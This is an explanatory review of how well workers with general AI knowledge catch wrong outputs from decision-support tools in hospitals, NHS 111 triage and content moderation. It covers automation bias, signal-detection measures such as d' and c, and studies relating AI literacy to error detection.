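# How well workers who understand algorithms in the abstract detect bad outputs on the job

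## What do these workers see, and what does it mean to understand an algorithm?

A decision support tool is software that gives a worker a score, label, script, draft or recommendation while leaving the worker some say over the outcome. Hospitals, call centres and social media companies use such tools for much of their work, and they rely on staff to catch the wrong outputs. Few of those staff have trained in building or evaluating algorithms. They are non-experts in that sense, although a nurse or an experienced call screener may well be an expert in their own trade. A common proposal is to teach them how artificial intelligence works, in the expectation that this will help them spot its mistakes. Experiments can test whether it does, but the first question is what a mistake looks like to someone at work.

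### What is on the screen

A hospital nurse sees a risk score or an alert, which software typically computes from the patient's electronic record. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, with 14 years' experience. He was helping in the emergency department when a flag for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, came up for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, but Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, realised that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid, and refused the charge nurse's order to give it. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment. The flag may have been right about the sepsis, but the treatment it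 prompted was wrong for this patient, and nothing on the screen showed that.

A call handler on NHS 111, the English health service's urgent advice line, sees a series of questions from software called NHS Pathways, which supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month by telephone, online and in person. In a letter to a coroner, NHS England (2026) explains that the handler picks the pathway that fits the caller's main problem, and the questions then run from life-threatening symptoms down to less urgent ones. The assessment stops when it reaches a level of care, such as an ambulance or a call back from a clinician. It rules out serious causes but does not diagnose. Most handlers are "non-clinical health advisors". In a separate letter, NHS England (2026) records another coroner's concern that these advisors generally have no medical or nursing qualifications.

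A call that produces a wrong result here can still appear to finish normally. After Christine Clegg, aged 79, fell in her care home in 2025, a staff member told the 111 operator that she had "put herself on the floor" and had a "bump" to her head. The operator followed the script for scratches, grazes and minor wounds, which ended in first-aid advice. Clegg had a brain haemorrhage and later died in hospital. In the coroner's report, *Christine Clegg*, Robinson (2026) concludes that the operator should have followed the head-injury script, and attributes the choice of script to the information the care home gave.

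For a content moderator, the output is a label on a post, such as hateful conduct or graphic violence. The label is wrong when the post contains a forbidden word or image but breaks no rule. In 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, admitted that it had wrongly removed part of a set of images honouring lesbian relationships. The Advocate quotes the company as saying that the disputed term appeared "in a reclaimed, positive, self-referential context". According to Gay Sonoma, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, found that the reviewers had looked at one image and not at the whole set, and the image they removed did not contain the slur. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists the removal as overturned, and the Board has grouped five more appeals from the same year under the heading "Slurs in Positive Context".

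People made that mistake, however the post first reached them. Not every flag comes from a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories. The Oversight Board cites a report in which Meta says it relies on users instead of proactive detection for many types of violation. A classifier that reacts to a word regardless of context would make the same mistake, and a moderator who sees only the flagged image has little information to correct it.

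In all these cases the wrong output looked just like a right one. The evidence of the error was outside the output, on the patient's chest, in a script the operator had not opened, or in the rest of the post.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Hart caught the error through domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the work itself. Neither a course on machine learning nor figures on how often the sepsis model is wrong would have given him a reason to think about kidneys. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, says in Scientific American that such models mostly analyse the electronic record, which omits much of what clinicians notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

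System-specific knowledge is knowledge of how one particular tool behaves, including the kinds of case it gets wrong. In the Clegg call, the relevant knowledge was how two triage scripts differ. Robinson points out that under the head-injury script, a caller who answers no to every question still ends up speaking to a clinician. Under the minor-wounds script, the same caller can end up with first-aid advice. An operator who knew this would have seen that the reassuring result came from the choice of script and was weak evidence about the injury. General knowledge of AI would not have revealed this, and a nurse who heard only the played-down account might have found first-aid advice reasonable. Clinical knowledge might still have helped, since a nurse might also have asked more about the bleeding.

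Another 111 call shows how detailed this knowledge can be. In January 2025 the son of Muluembet Yohanes reported that she had been vomiting after brain surgery. The handler found no category for neurosurgery and recorded a "head injury", which gave the call a higher priority than it would otherwise have had, according to *Muluembet Yohanes* (Lee, 2026). So a wrong entry can raise a call's priority as well as lower it. In its reply, NHS England pointed to a route for patients with a "predetermined management plan", which covers recent hospital discharge, and to a question about operations in the previous seven days. Some calls end before that question because the symptoms lead to an outcome first. A handler has to know these details of NHS Pathways, and would have to learn new ones for a different product.

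Research on hospital staff suggests what such learning might include. *Knowledge Workers' Perspectives on AI Training for Responsible AI Use* (Zhang and Lee, 2025) summarises earlier work on what medical experts need to know when they first encounter a tool. They need to know what it can do, what data it uses and how, how severe its judgements tend to be, which measure its developers optimised, and why the organisation adopted it.

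AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail, not tied to one tool or job. Suppose a clinic nurse photographs a mole with a new camera, and a tool that has done well for months returns a low risk of cancer. The mole also looks ordinary to the nurse. Only someone who knows that a model may perform badly on inputs unlike its training data has grounds for asking whether the new camera matters. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this failure, in which a usually reliable system is given an unfamiliar input and still predicts a low risk of malignancy with high confidence. Knowing about it gives the nurse a reason to get a second opinion, but someone else must still be able to assess the mole.

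### What counts as AI literacy

The most familiar definition comes from *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which describes a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko drew the competencies from a review of 150 documents, looking for what experts think non-technical learners should know and what such learners tend to get wrong. The 17 competencies do not require programming and are grouped under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it.

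Several items on the list relate directly to error. One is knowing which types of problems AI handles well or badly, and using this to decide when to rely on human skills. Another is understanding that training examples affect an algorithm's results. Other items are less relevant to anyone's job, such as telling narrow AI from general AI or discussing what makes an entity intelligent. Long and Magerko offered the framework as a starting point for discussion, and had not tested whether people who master the list perform better with a tool.

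A competing view holds that literacy is the capacity to act well with AI in a given setting, and that abstract knowledge is a poor stand-in for it. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, base their argument for this view on a US Navy training programme for people who will operate AI systems but not build them. One question on an established literacy test, which they adapted, requires knowing that natural language processing is a subfield of AI. Their own scenario test instead describes a model that predicts landing-gear failures, and engineers who often write only "mechanical issue" in their maintenance reports. The trainee has to work out that such vague labels leave the model with little to learn from. General knowledge also goes out of date. Bogart and colleagues cite a test question suggesting that people could unmask an AI by making ironic remarks,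 which AI can now understand.

*With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga, 2025) goes further in the same direction. Drawing on a literature review and 28 interviews with knowledge workers, it treats AI literacy as a toolbox of knowledge, skills and personal dispositions, including domain expertise. Each use of AI calls for a different combination of these. The paper also calls for "role-ability fit", meaning that an organisation should give people only the responsibilities they can handle.

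The situated view is a good guide to training, but it complicates testing whether literacy helps people catch errors. If being literate means handling AI well in one's job, then literate workers catch more errors almost by definition. The narrower sense leaves that question open, and it also matches the choice an employer faces between a general course on AI, practice with the tool in use, and more training in the work itself.

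### Ways of relying on a tool badly

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from psychologists who studied cockpits. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians let a computer's mistaken reading of a heart tracing stand in a quarter of cases. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can lead even "otherwise knowledgeable users" into obvious errors.

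*Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of mistake people make with automated systems, according to what the machine did. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it. For example, a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs when no alert appears. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite that information. For example, a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert. Omission errors are harder to guard against at work because there is nothing on the screen to question.

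Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, as when a moderator takes down a harmless post because an algorithm mislabeled it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students overrode correct alerts about dangerous prescriptions in about 8% of the scenarios where such alerts appeared.

Workers may also follow an output they believe is wrong. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert she disagreed with, and the test came back negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports her explanation that an override needed a doctor's approval and that she risked discipline if she was wrong. The hospital says such protocols are recommendations. Beebe had detected the error but, as she saw it, lacked the authority to act on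 her judgment, and more AI literacy would not have given her that authority.

### The assumption under test

Much workplace training in AI, and some of the law on human oversight, is based on the assumption that a worker who knows how algorithms fail will notice when one has failed. There is a sensible case for this, since nobody can check everything, and a person who knows which kinds of cases a model tends to get wrong can focus on those. Long and Magerko argue that accurate knowledge of what AI does well and badly helps people decide when to trust it. Bogart and colleagues suggest that an AI-literate trainee could recognise that a vision system is failing because its surroundings differ from those in its training data, and then collect better images.

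The main reason for doubt is that a worker can know that an algorithm makes errors without knowing which outputs are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an outside evaluation of the sepsis model that the health-software company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. (Epic has since released a second version, which it says performs better.) A nurse who knew these figures would expect 88 of every 100 alerts to be false. If she ignored all 100 she would miss 12 patients with sepsis, and if she acted on them all she would treat 88 people unnecessarily. The 12% figure applies equally to every alert, so she cannot use it to tell which ones are true. She needs evidence that differs between true and false alerts, and this usually has to come from the patient. The ability to tell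 wrong outputs from right ones is called discrimination, and being more suspicious of all outputs does not improve it.

General knowledge can still help if it leads to a cue the worker can see, like the new camera in the clinic, but many causes of failure offer no such cue. Sánchez describes an algorithm that used past spending on health care as a proxy for illness. It selected too few Black patients because less is spent on them than on other patients who are equally ill. A literate user might know that a badly chosen proxy can do this, but nothing in an individual score would have revealed it. Health advisors on NHS 111 learn the motto "If in doubt, shout", and a clinician must be available to them at all hours, but this safeguard depends on something in the call raising a doubt.

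Two experiments suggest that a warning may achieve little even where checking is easy. In one, reported by Skitka, 80 undergraduates carried out a simulated flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid. The experimenters told this half that the aid was imperfect and the gauges were always accurate. These students still missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that the aid failed to report, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 instructions that the gauges contradicted. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so misplaced faith in the aid does not explain their errors. Ignoring the aid would not have helped them overall either, since the group with the aid responded correctly to more events in total.

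Lyell and colleagues told 120 medical students that prescribing alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the system's drug reference. The students withheld a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios when they saw a false alert, compared with 7% when they worked without alerts. Both experiments used students. A one-sentence warning teaches far less than an education in how algorithms fail, and neither group had learned what kinds of case their tool was likely to get wrong.

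## How can error detection be measured?

The overall accuracy of decisions made with a decision support tool mainly reflects the tool, so it is a poor measure of how well a worker checks the outputs. If the tool is right in 95 of every 100 cases, a worker who accepts every output unread will make 95 correct decisions, and a worker who studies each one may do no better.

Counting how often workers agree with the tool is also a misleading measure of error detection. A moderator who confirms a label may have deferred to it or reached the same view independently, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a count of agreements cannot distinguish the two. Such a count also gives the same credit for accepting a wrong output as for accepting a right one.

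Studies can measure error detection by reporting accuracy separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, for example, reports how often students followed false alerts and how often they overrode correct ones. A single accuracy score would have combined the two results, and it would have depended on how many false alerts the experimenters included.

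### Discrimination and threshold

A worker can catch more wrong outputs by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates this tendency from skill at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a right output is a false alarm, and accepting one is called a "correct rejection" because the worker has rejected the idea that something is wrong. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the worker rejects, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs rejected.

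*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the standard model behind these rates as two bell-shaped curves along a line of increasing evidence. Applied to checking a tool's outputs, the model has one curve for how much suspicion right outputs arouse and another for wrong outputs. The curves overlap because some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The worker sets a threshold on the line and rejects any output above it. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. H can rise while F stays the same only if the curves move apart, meaning the worker has become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

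Two formulas recover the distance between the curves (d', pronounced "d-prime") and the position of the threshold (c):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the worker rejects correct outputs as often as wrong ones. A positive c means the worker needs a lot of evidence before rejecting an output, and a negative c means the worker needs only a little.

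Take 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and three workers who check them all.

| | Worker A | Worker B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.52 | undefined |
| c | 0.51 | 0.08 | undefined |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Agreement with the tool | 80 | 69 | 100 |

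For Worker A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. Worker B catches three more errors and would look better on a test that counted only caught errors. But B's discrimination is practically the same as A's. B just flags outputs more readily, and makes fewer correct decisions than someone who never checks. Worker A agrees with the tool 80 times, the same number of times the tool is right, but 8 of those 80 outputs were wrong.

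A hospital may still prefer B. Compared with A, B prevents three more errors but raises eight more false alarms, which is better overall if a missed error is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. With an unsafe drug dose, it probably is. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so lax checking scores better when the tool is usually right. A worker with A's discrimination would maximise accuracy by raising the threshold further, catching only about 9 of the 20 wrong outputs but getting about 85 decisions right.

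*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to design tests of AI use, warns that counting only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors, and scoring people on whether they avoid marking the true ones as wrong.

The measures need a fair amount of data. With only 20 wrong outputs, the standard error of d' is about 0.34 for both A and B, so a real difference between two workers could go unnoticed. A worker who catches all 20 has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, which gives 20.5/21, or 0.98. The false alarm rate is corrected in the same way. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that hits can fall because discrimination has worsened, in which case F rises, or because the threshold has gone up, in which case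 F falls. These two explanations are hard to tell apart when F is already close to zero, because it cannot fall much further.

Medical researchers also use the method to study decisions made without AI. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* applies it to doctors deciding whether to transfer injured patients. The usual percentages of under- and over-triage do not separate a doctor's ability to recognise severe injuries from a general tendency to transfer patients. In research on AI advice, Peters and Scharlau (2025) used the method in *Interacting with fallible AI* to test the effect of telling people to stay sceptical.

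An experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that people with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller analysed the answers of 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and some saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there, which changed their mix of mistakes. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was there, but their knowledge didn't affect how much evidence they needed before saying so.

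In that experiment, a hit meant spotting a theme, not catching an AI error. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), by contrast, counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, and uses only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. If Worker A's decisions are coded this way, H becomes 0.90 and F becomes 0.40. The d' is still 1.53, but c changes from 0.51 to −0.51, so anyone comparing thresholds across studies has to check how each study coded decisions.

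### What researchers actually report

Most experiments on reliance use simpler measures than signal detection. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, most published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 8 under-reliance and 8 agreement with the AI. The review lists no signal detection measures. These are also the more careful studies, since the review excluded work that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

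Five of the 13 studies that measured over-reliance did not report under-reliance. In those studies, an intervention that made people reject more of everything could look like a success, just as Worker B looks better than Worker A on hits alone. The review's measure of over-reliance also changes with the tool's error rate, even if people behave in the same way. This is because its formula divides the number of times people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one by all cases of initial disagreement, including those where the AI was right.

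Two newer measures avoid this. Relative self-reliance, which nine studies used, is how often people keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance, which ten used, is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. The first resembles a hit rate, and the second resembles one minus a false alarm rate. Both omit cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer, which are perhaps the hardest errors to catch. Both also require people to answer before seeing the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did, whereas a nurse who opens a record with a sepsis flag already on it has no first answer.

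The participants were rarely workers doing their own jobs. Twenty of the studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Their results are better evidence about how people in general treat advice than about how experienced triage nurses or call handlers treat it.

### Planted errors, natural faults and observation

To calculate H and F, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, and the easiest way is to plant the errors. Researchers can then show every participant the same error, randomly assign people to training or no training, and attribute any difference in detection to the training.

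A drawback of planting errors is that the researchers choose them, and the hit rate depends on the size of the errors as well as on the skill of the people checking. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted wrong ratings among correct ones and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and mistakenly flagged 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Participants in a simulation also know that their carelessness won't harm a patient or caller, and they may suspect that some of the outputs are traps.

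Natural faults in a deployed tool do not have these problems. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations, or 58%, reached the final clinical documentation. This is direct evidence that bad advice gets past clinicians at work. But a miss rate without a false alarm rate cannot show whether the clinicians were poor at telling good advice from bad or simply inclined to accept advice. The figure also leaves out any harmful recommendations that nobody recognised.

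Collections of known failures are more selective still. A coroner's investigation of Christine Clegg's death revealed the mistake in her 111 call. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the public AI Incident Database and used three language models to pick out those involving over-reliance. Such records help show how errors get through, but they cannot give a detection rate because errors that workers quietly correct seldom become incidents.

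An on-site observer can see whether a nurse opened the patient's notes, how many callers were waiting, and whom a moderator asked for a second opinion. Observation can also reveal that a worker noticed an error but didn't act on it, which a study that records only final decisions will miss. In Melissa Beebe's case, a computer log would have shown a nurse accepting a sepsis alert, but an observer who talked to her would have learned that she thought it was wrong. Similarly, the experts in *EduPanel* could often tell whether the AI was right, yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where it was wrong and 17% where it was right.

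But the observer often cannot tell at the time whether an output was wrong. The observer may also see too few errors to measure how well workers detect them. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and a worker handles 50 cases a shift, the observer can expect to see one error per shift. And workers may check more carefully while someone is watching them.

Some employers can plant test items with known answers in live work to test workers under conditions closer to normal. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes how DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, does this. The platform mixes images with known answers among those that still need labels, and uses the known ones to give feedback and score workers. This method would suit content moderation well enough, but would be harder to use in a hospital,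 because a fake alert about a patient could lead staff to treat that patient unnecessarily.

### Errors that are too common, and studies that are too short

Experimenters tend to need many wrong outputs to get a usable hit rate, so they make their tools err more often than an employer would tolerate. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the AI was wrong 30% of the time. This matters because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When these cells made up 10% of the images, the students missed 51.1% of them. As the cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

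*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports similar figures from other visual searches, in which untrained observers missed 40% or more of targets when targets appeared in 10% or fewer of the images. It also describes other researchers' tests of seven ways to reduce such misses, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. They also raised false alarms, which suggests that observers lowered their threshold for reporting a target more than they improved at spotting one.

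These people were looking for cells or other objects, not for a tool's mistakes, but Lyell and colleagues cite research on automation with a similar finding, that more accurate systems increase automation bias. A worker who catches 60% of errors in a simulation where 20% of outputs are wrong will probably catch a smaller share on the job if only 2% are wrong.

Rare errors also make false alarms more of a burden. Suppose Worker A kept the same H and F while checking 1,000 outputs, of which 20 were wrong. A would reject 12 wrong outputs and 98 right ones, so only about one rejection in nine would be justified. Few employers would accept that for long. Some tools make errors often, however: most alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model were false. Because error rates vary, a simulation should match the rate of the tool being studied.

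The mix of test items can alter behaviour. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, Epping and colleagues held the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the unlabelled images but varied it in the images that gave feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the share in the feedback images was 50% than when it was 20%. An employer who plants many errors to measure vigilance may therefore raise it, and it may drop again when the test ends.

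Performance in a single session is also a poor guide to performance after long use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how behaviour changes over time. They distinguish the immediate effect, which is the change in outcomes when someone first uses the tool, from the habituation effect, which is the difference between having used it all along and using it for the first time now. The two add up to the global effect, which compares constant use with no use at all. If a tool improved decisions by five percentage points at first and habituation then worsened them by seven, the lasting result would be a two-point loss, but a one-day trial would show a five-point gain.

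Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is the difference in performance between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it. This effect matters in a common design where the same worker handles some cases with the tool and some without. The unaided cases are meant to show normal performance, but using the tool on the other cases may have made the worker less practised or better informed. Wang and Baiocchi's proposed trial avoids this problem by having some workers always use the tool, some never use it, and the rest start or stop at different times.

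### Who decides that an output was wrong?

Every measure described so far assumes a correct answer to compare with, but competent people in clinical work and content moderation often disagree about what that answer is. Chen and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 decisions by AI systems, all of which an AI judge had flagged as errors. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error that needed correcting, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was clinically unacceptable.

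Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, averaged over all decisions. Chance agreement is the share expected if they had given the same overall mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If annotators say "error" and "no error" equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.28 means that 64% of pairs agree on average.

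The same kappa can correspond to much higher agreement when one answer dominates. If 90% of the answers were "error", this kappa would mean that about 87% of pairs agreed. This may partly explain the low kappa here, since the AI judge had flagged all 50 decisions as errors. Still, the low kappa shows that the annotators agreed little on which of the flagged decisions were not errors.

In the main study, three annotators rated each of 150 flagged errors, and a senior physician settled the sharpest disagreements. This process confirmed 84 of the errors. If a hospital had used the AI judge's 150 flags as its answer key, a worker whose judgement matched the physicians' perfectly would have identified 84 of the 150 as errors, a hit rate of 0.56, and the hospital might have sent that worker for retraining.

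Adding more judges and taking a majority vote usually helps, but it can fail when errors are rare. In the cell-labelling data, where cancerous cells made up 10% of the images, a majority vote of seven students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells than the average student did. More than half of the individual answers on those cells were wrong, so voting made the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

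Drafts and summaries by language models raise a different problem because they can be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a person may accept one claim in a text and doubt the next, so neither "accept" nor "reject" describes their response to the whole text. For example, a call-centre worker might correct the refund amount in an AI summary but leave a wrong date in place. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* scores each statement separately, which would count the refund amount as a hit and the date as a miss, but someone must still determine which statements are false.

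Planting errors avoids much of this dispute, since researchers can start from a case with an agreed answer and change it. But this method favours clear-cut mistakes. A nurse who catches nine in ten of them may do much worse on the kind of decision Chen and colleagues' annotators disagreed about.

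## Do people who know more about AI catch more of its errors?

One way to test the assumption is to measure what people already know about AI and see whether those who know more catch more wrong outputs. The studies closest to this design have found weak or inconsistent links. Most measured a skill related to error detection, such as reading a dashboard or doing a task well with AI's help. None assigned knowledge at random, so the people who knew more may also have been more careful or better at reasoning.

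### A general test and a naval one

Bogart and colleagues followed two cohorts of 13 trainees through a robotics course that Carnegie Mellon University ran for the US Navy. Six modules covered AI, and trainees practised operating AI systems, judging data and recognising failures. The first cohort took an established test of general AI literacy. The researchers then dropped 17 of its questions as esoteric, outdated or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones for the second cohort. In one question on the revised test, trainees have to pick the false statement about generative AI from four options. The false statement is that generative AI has a deep understanding of the content it generates.

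The second cohort also took a multiple-choice test with questions about naval work, as part of a competition at the end of the course. The landing-gear question described earlier comes from this test. One of its wrong answers is that the model will become more accurate on its own as it processes more data.

Scores on the general tests did not rise significantly in either cohort (p = 0.165 and p = 0.28), although scores on short quizzes about the modules did. The second cohort did worse on questions about data after the course than before. Bogart and colleagues think this is because trainees practise handling data in the course, but it does not stress the terminology. They also dropped a question about the worst problem with "black box" AI, whose workings users cannot see. Trainees did worse on it after the course, but their most common wrong answer, that people may trust such a system without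 question, is a sensible one for someone whose job includes checking outputs.

Five intelligence specialists who had not taken the course joined the second competition. Ten people completed every measure, and their scores correlated as follows, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Practical task | Revised general test | Naval scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and organising photographs to train a model | 0.51 | 0.39 |
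| Answering open questions about that work | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to recognise objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Bogart and colleagues conclude that the scenario test is the better measure of applied literacy. It may be, but a sample of ten people is too small to show it. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the 0.70 does. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.13 to 0.92 for the 0.70 correlation and about −0.46 to 0.76 for the 0.24 correlation, so the true values could be the same. The two tests also correlated at 0.74 with each other, which suggests that they measured much the same thing.

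The lack of improvement in general scores is also weak evidence. A study of 13 people could easily miss a modest improvement, and according to the paper's text, a scheduling mishap left only three of the first cohort with a final score (a table in the paper gives 12). Even if the scenario test works better, Bogart and colleagues do not know whether the reason is its naval setting or that its questions require applying knowledge instead of recalling it. None of the practical tasks required anyone to catch a wrong output.

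### Confidence is not knowledge

Many researchers ask people to rate their own AI literacy instead of testing it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, asked 410 human resources managers in Germany to rate statements such as "I can explain how machine learning works at a general level", then used the ratings to sort the managers into low, medium and high literacy.

Each manager then looked at a dashboard that ranked job applicants. It gave the top candidate an A without explaining why, even though lower-ranked candidates matched the required skills better. Next, each manager saw a version with one of three explanations: the features that mattered most, a "what if" display of what would change the result, or the general ranking criteria. The managers rated how clear, useful and trustworthy each version was. They also judged five factual statements about it by answering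 "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

The managers who rated their own literacy highest had the poorest understanding of the plain dashboard. They averaged between 2.0 and 2.5 correct answers out of five, depending on which explanation they were about to see, while those who rated their literacy low averaged 2.7 to 2.9. Random guessing would give about 1.7. The gap between how much managers liked the dashboard and how well they understood it was clearest when ranking criteria were added. Managers with high self-ratings liked the dashboard better with the criteria, but their average score fell from 2.48 to 2.04.

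But high self-ratings did not always go with poor understanding. Among managers shown the most important features, those with high self-ratings improved from 1.98 to 3.35, the best result in the experiment. Some of that gain may be a return to normal, because this group had started well below the other groups with high self-ratings. With the "what if" display, managers with high self-ratings also scored slightly better than the rest. The experiment tested whether people could read a dashboard and included no recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong.

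Kalff and Simbeck suspect that the managers who rated themselves highly were overconfident. A self-rating reflects both knowledge and confidence, which could affect checking in opposite ways. Knowledge might help a nurse find an error in a risk score, while confidence might lead her to assume she would already have noticed one. Confidence could also make her more willing to override a score, whether or not it was wrong.

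Studies that rely on self-ratings can also miss a real effect of knowledge. Suppose that tested AI knowledge correlates at 0.5 with error detection, that self-ratings correlate at 0.4 with tested knowledge, and that self-ratings have no other connection with detection. Self-ratings and detection would then correlate at only 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). A study would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of finding a correlation that small, compared with about 30 for a correlation of 0.5.

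Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) argue in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* that people's beliefs about their own skill shape how they approach an AI system. This makes self-ratings useful for predicting behaviour. But an employer deciding whether to teach staff about AI needs to know the effect of knowledge itself, and a course could raise confidence without adding much knowledge.

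The relationship may also be nonlinear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and both AI and public experience of it have changed a great deal since. But if a little knowledge does make people more trusting and a lot does not, a single correlation across everyone could be close to zero despite both effects.

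### Tested knowledge at work

In *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026) compared the test scores of 87 nurses with their real work at a Romanian hospital where software monitors patients and alerts staff when someone may be deteriorating. The nurses answered 24 questions about the law on AI, data protection, consent, incident reporting and liability. Two auditors who did not know the scores checked how each nurse had dealt with ten alerts.

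The auditors checked compliance with five of the hospital's rules, which required nurses to record that they had verified the output, note the software version, tell the patient about the AI where required, report implausible outputs, and keep patient data out of unapproved tools. Forty-four nurses followed all five rules every time. After adjustment for other differences between the nurses, each extra 10 points on the 100-point legal test was associated with about five times the odds of full compliance. If one nurse had a 50% chance of full compliance, a similar nurse who scored 10 points higher would have about an 84% chance, though anything from about 67% to 93% would fit the data.

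This link is strong, but it is between knowing the rules and following them. A nurse could record that she had verified every alert and still accept the wrong ones. The rule on implausible outputs comes closest to testing error detection. It applied when an alert went off although the patient's vital signs were all normal, or when the nurse's own note described the output as inconsistent with the patient's condition. In the second case she had already noticed the problem, so the audit measured only whether she reported it. A nurse with no such cases passed automatically. Because the audit covered only alerts, it could not show whether nurses noticed patients the software had failed to flag.

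The nurses took the legal test after the audited period, so their knowledge may have resulted from good practice rather than caused it. Careful nurses may have learned the rules by following them.

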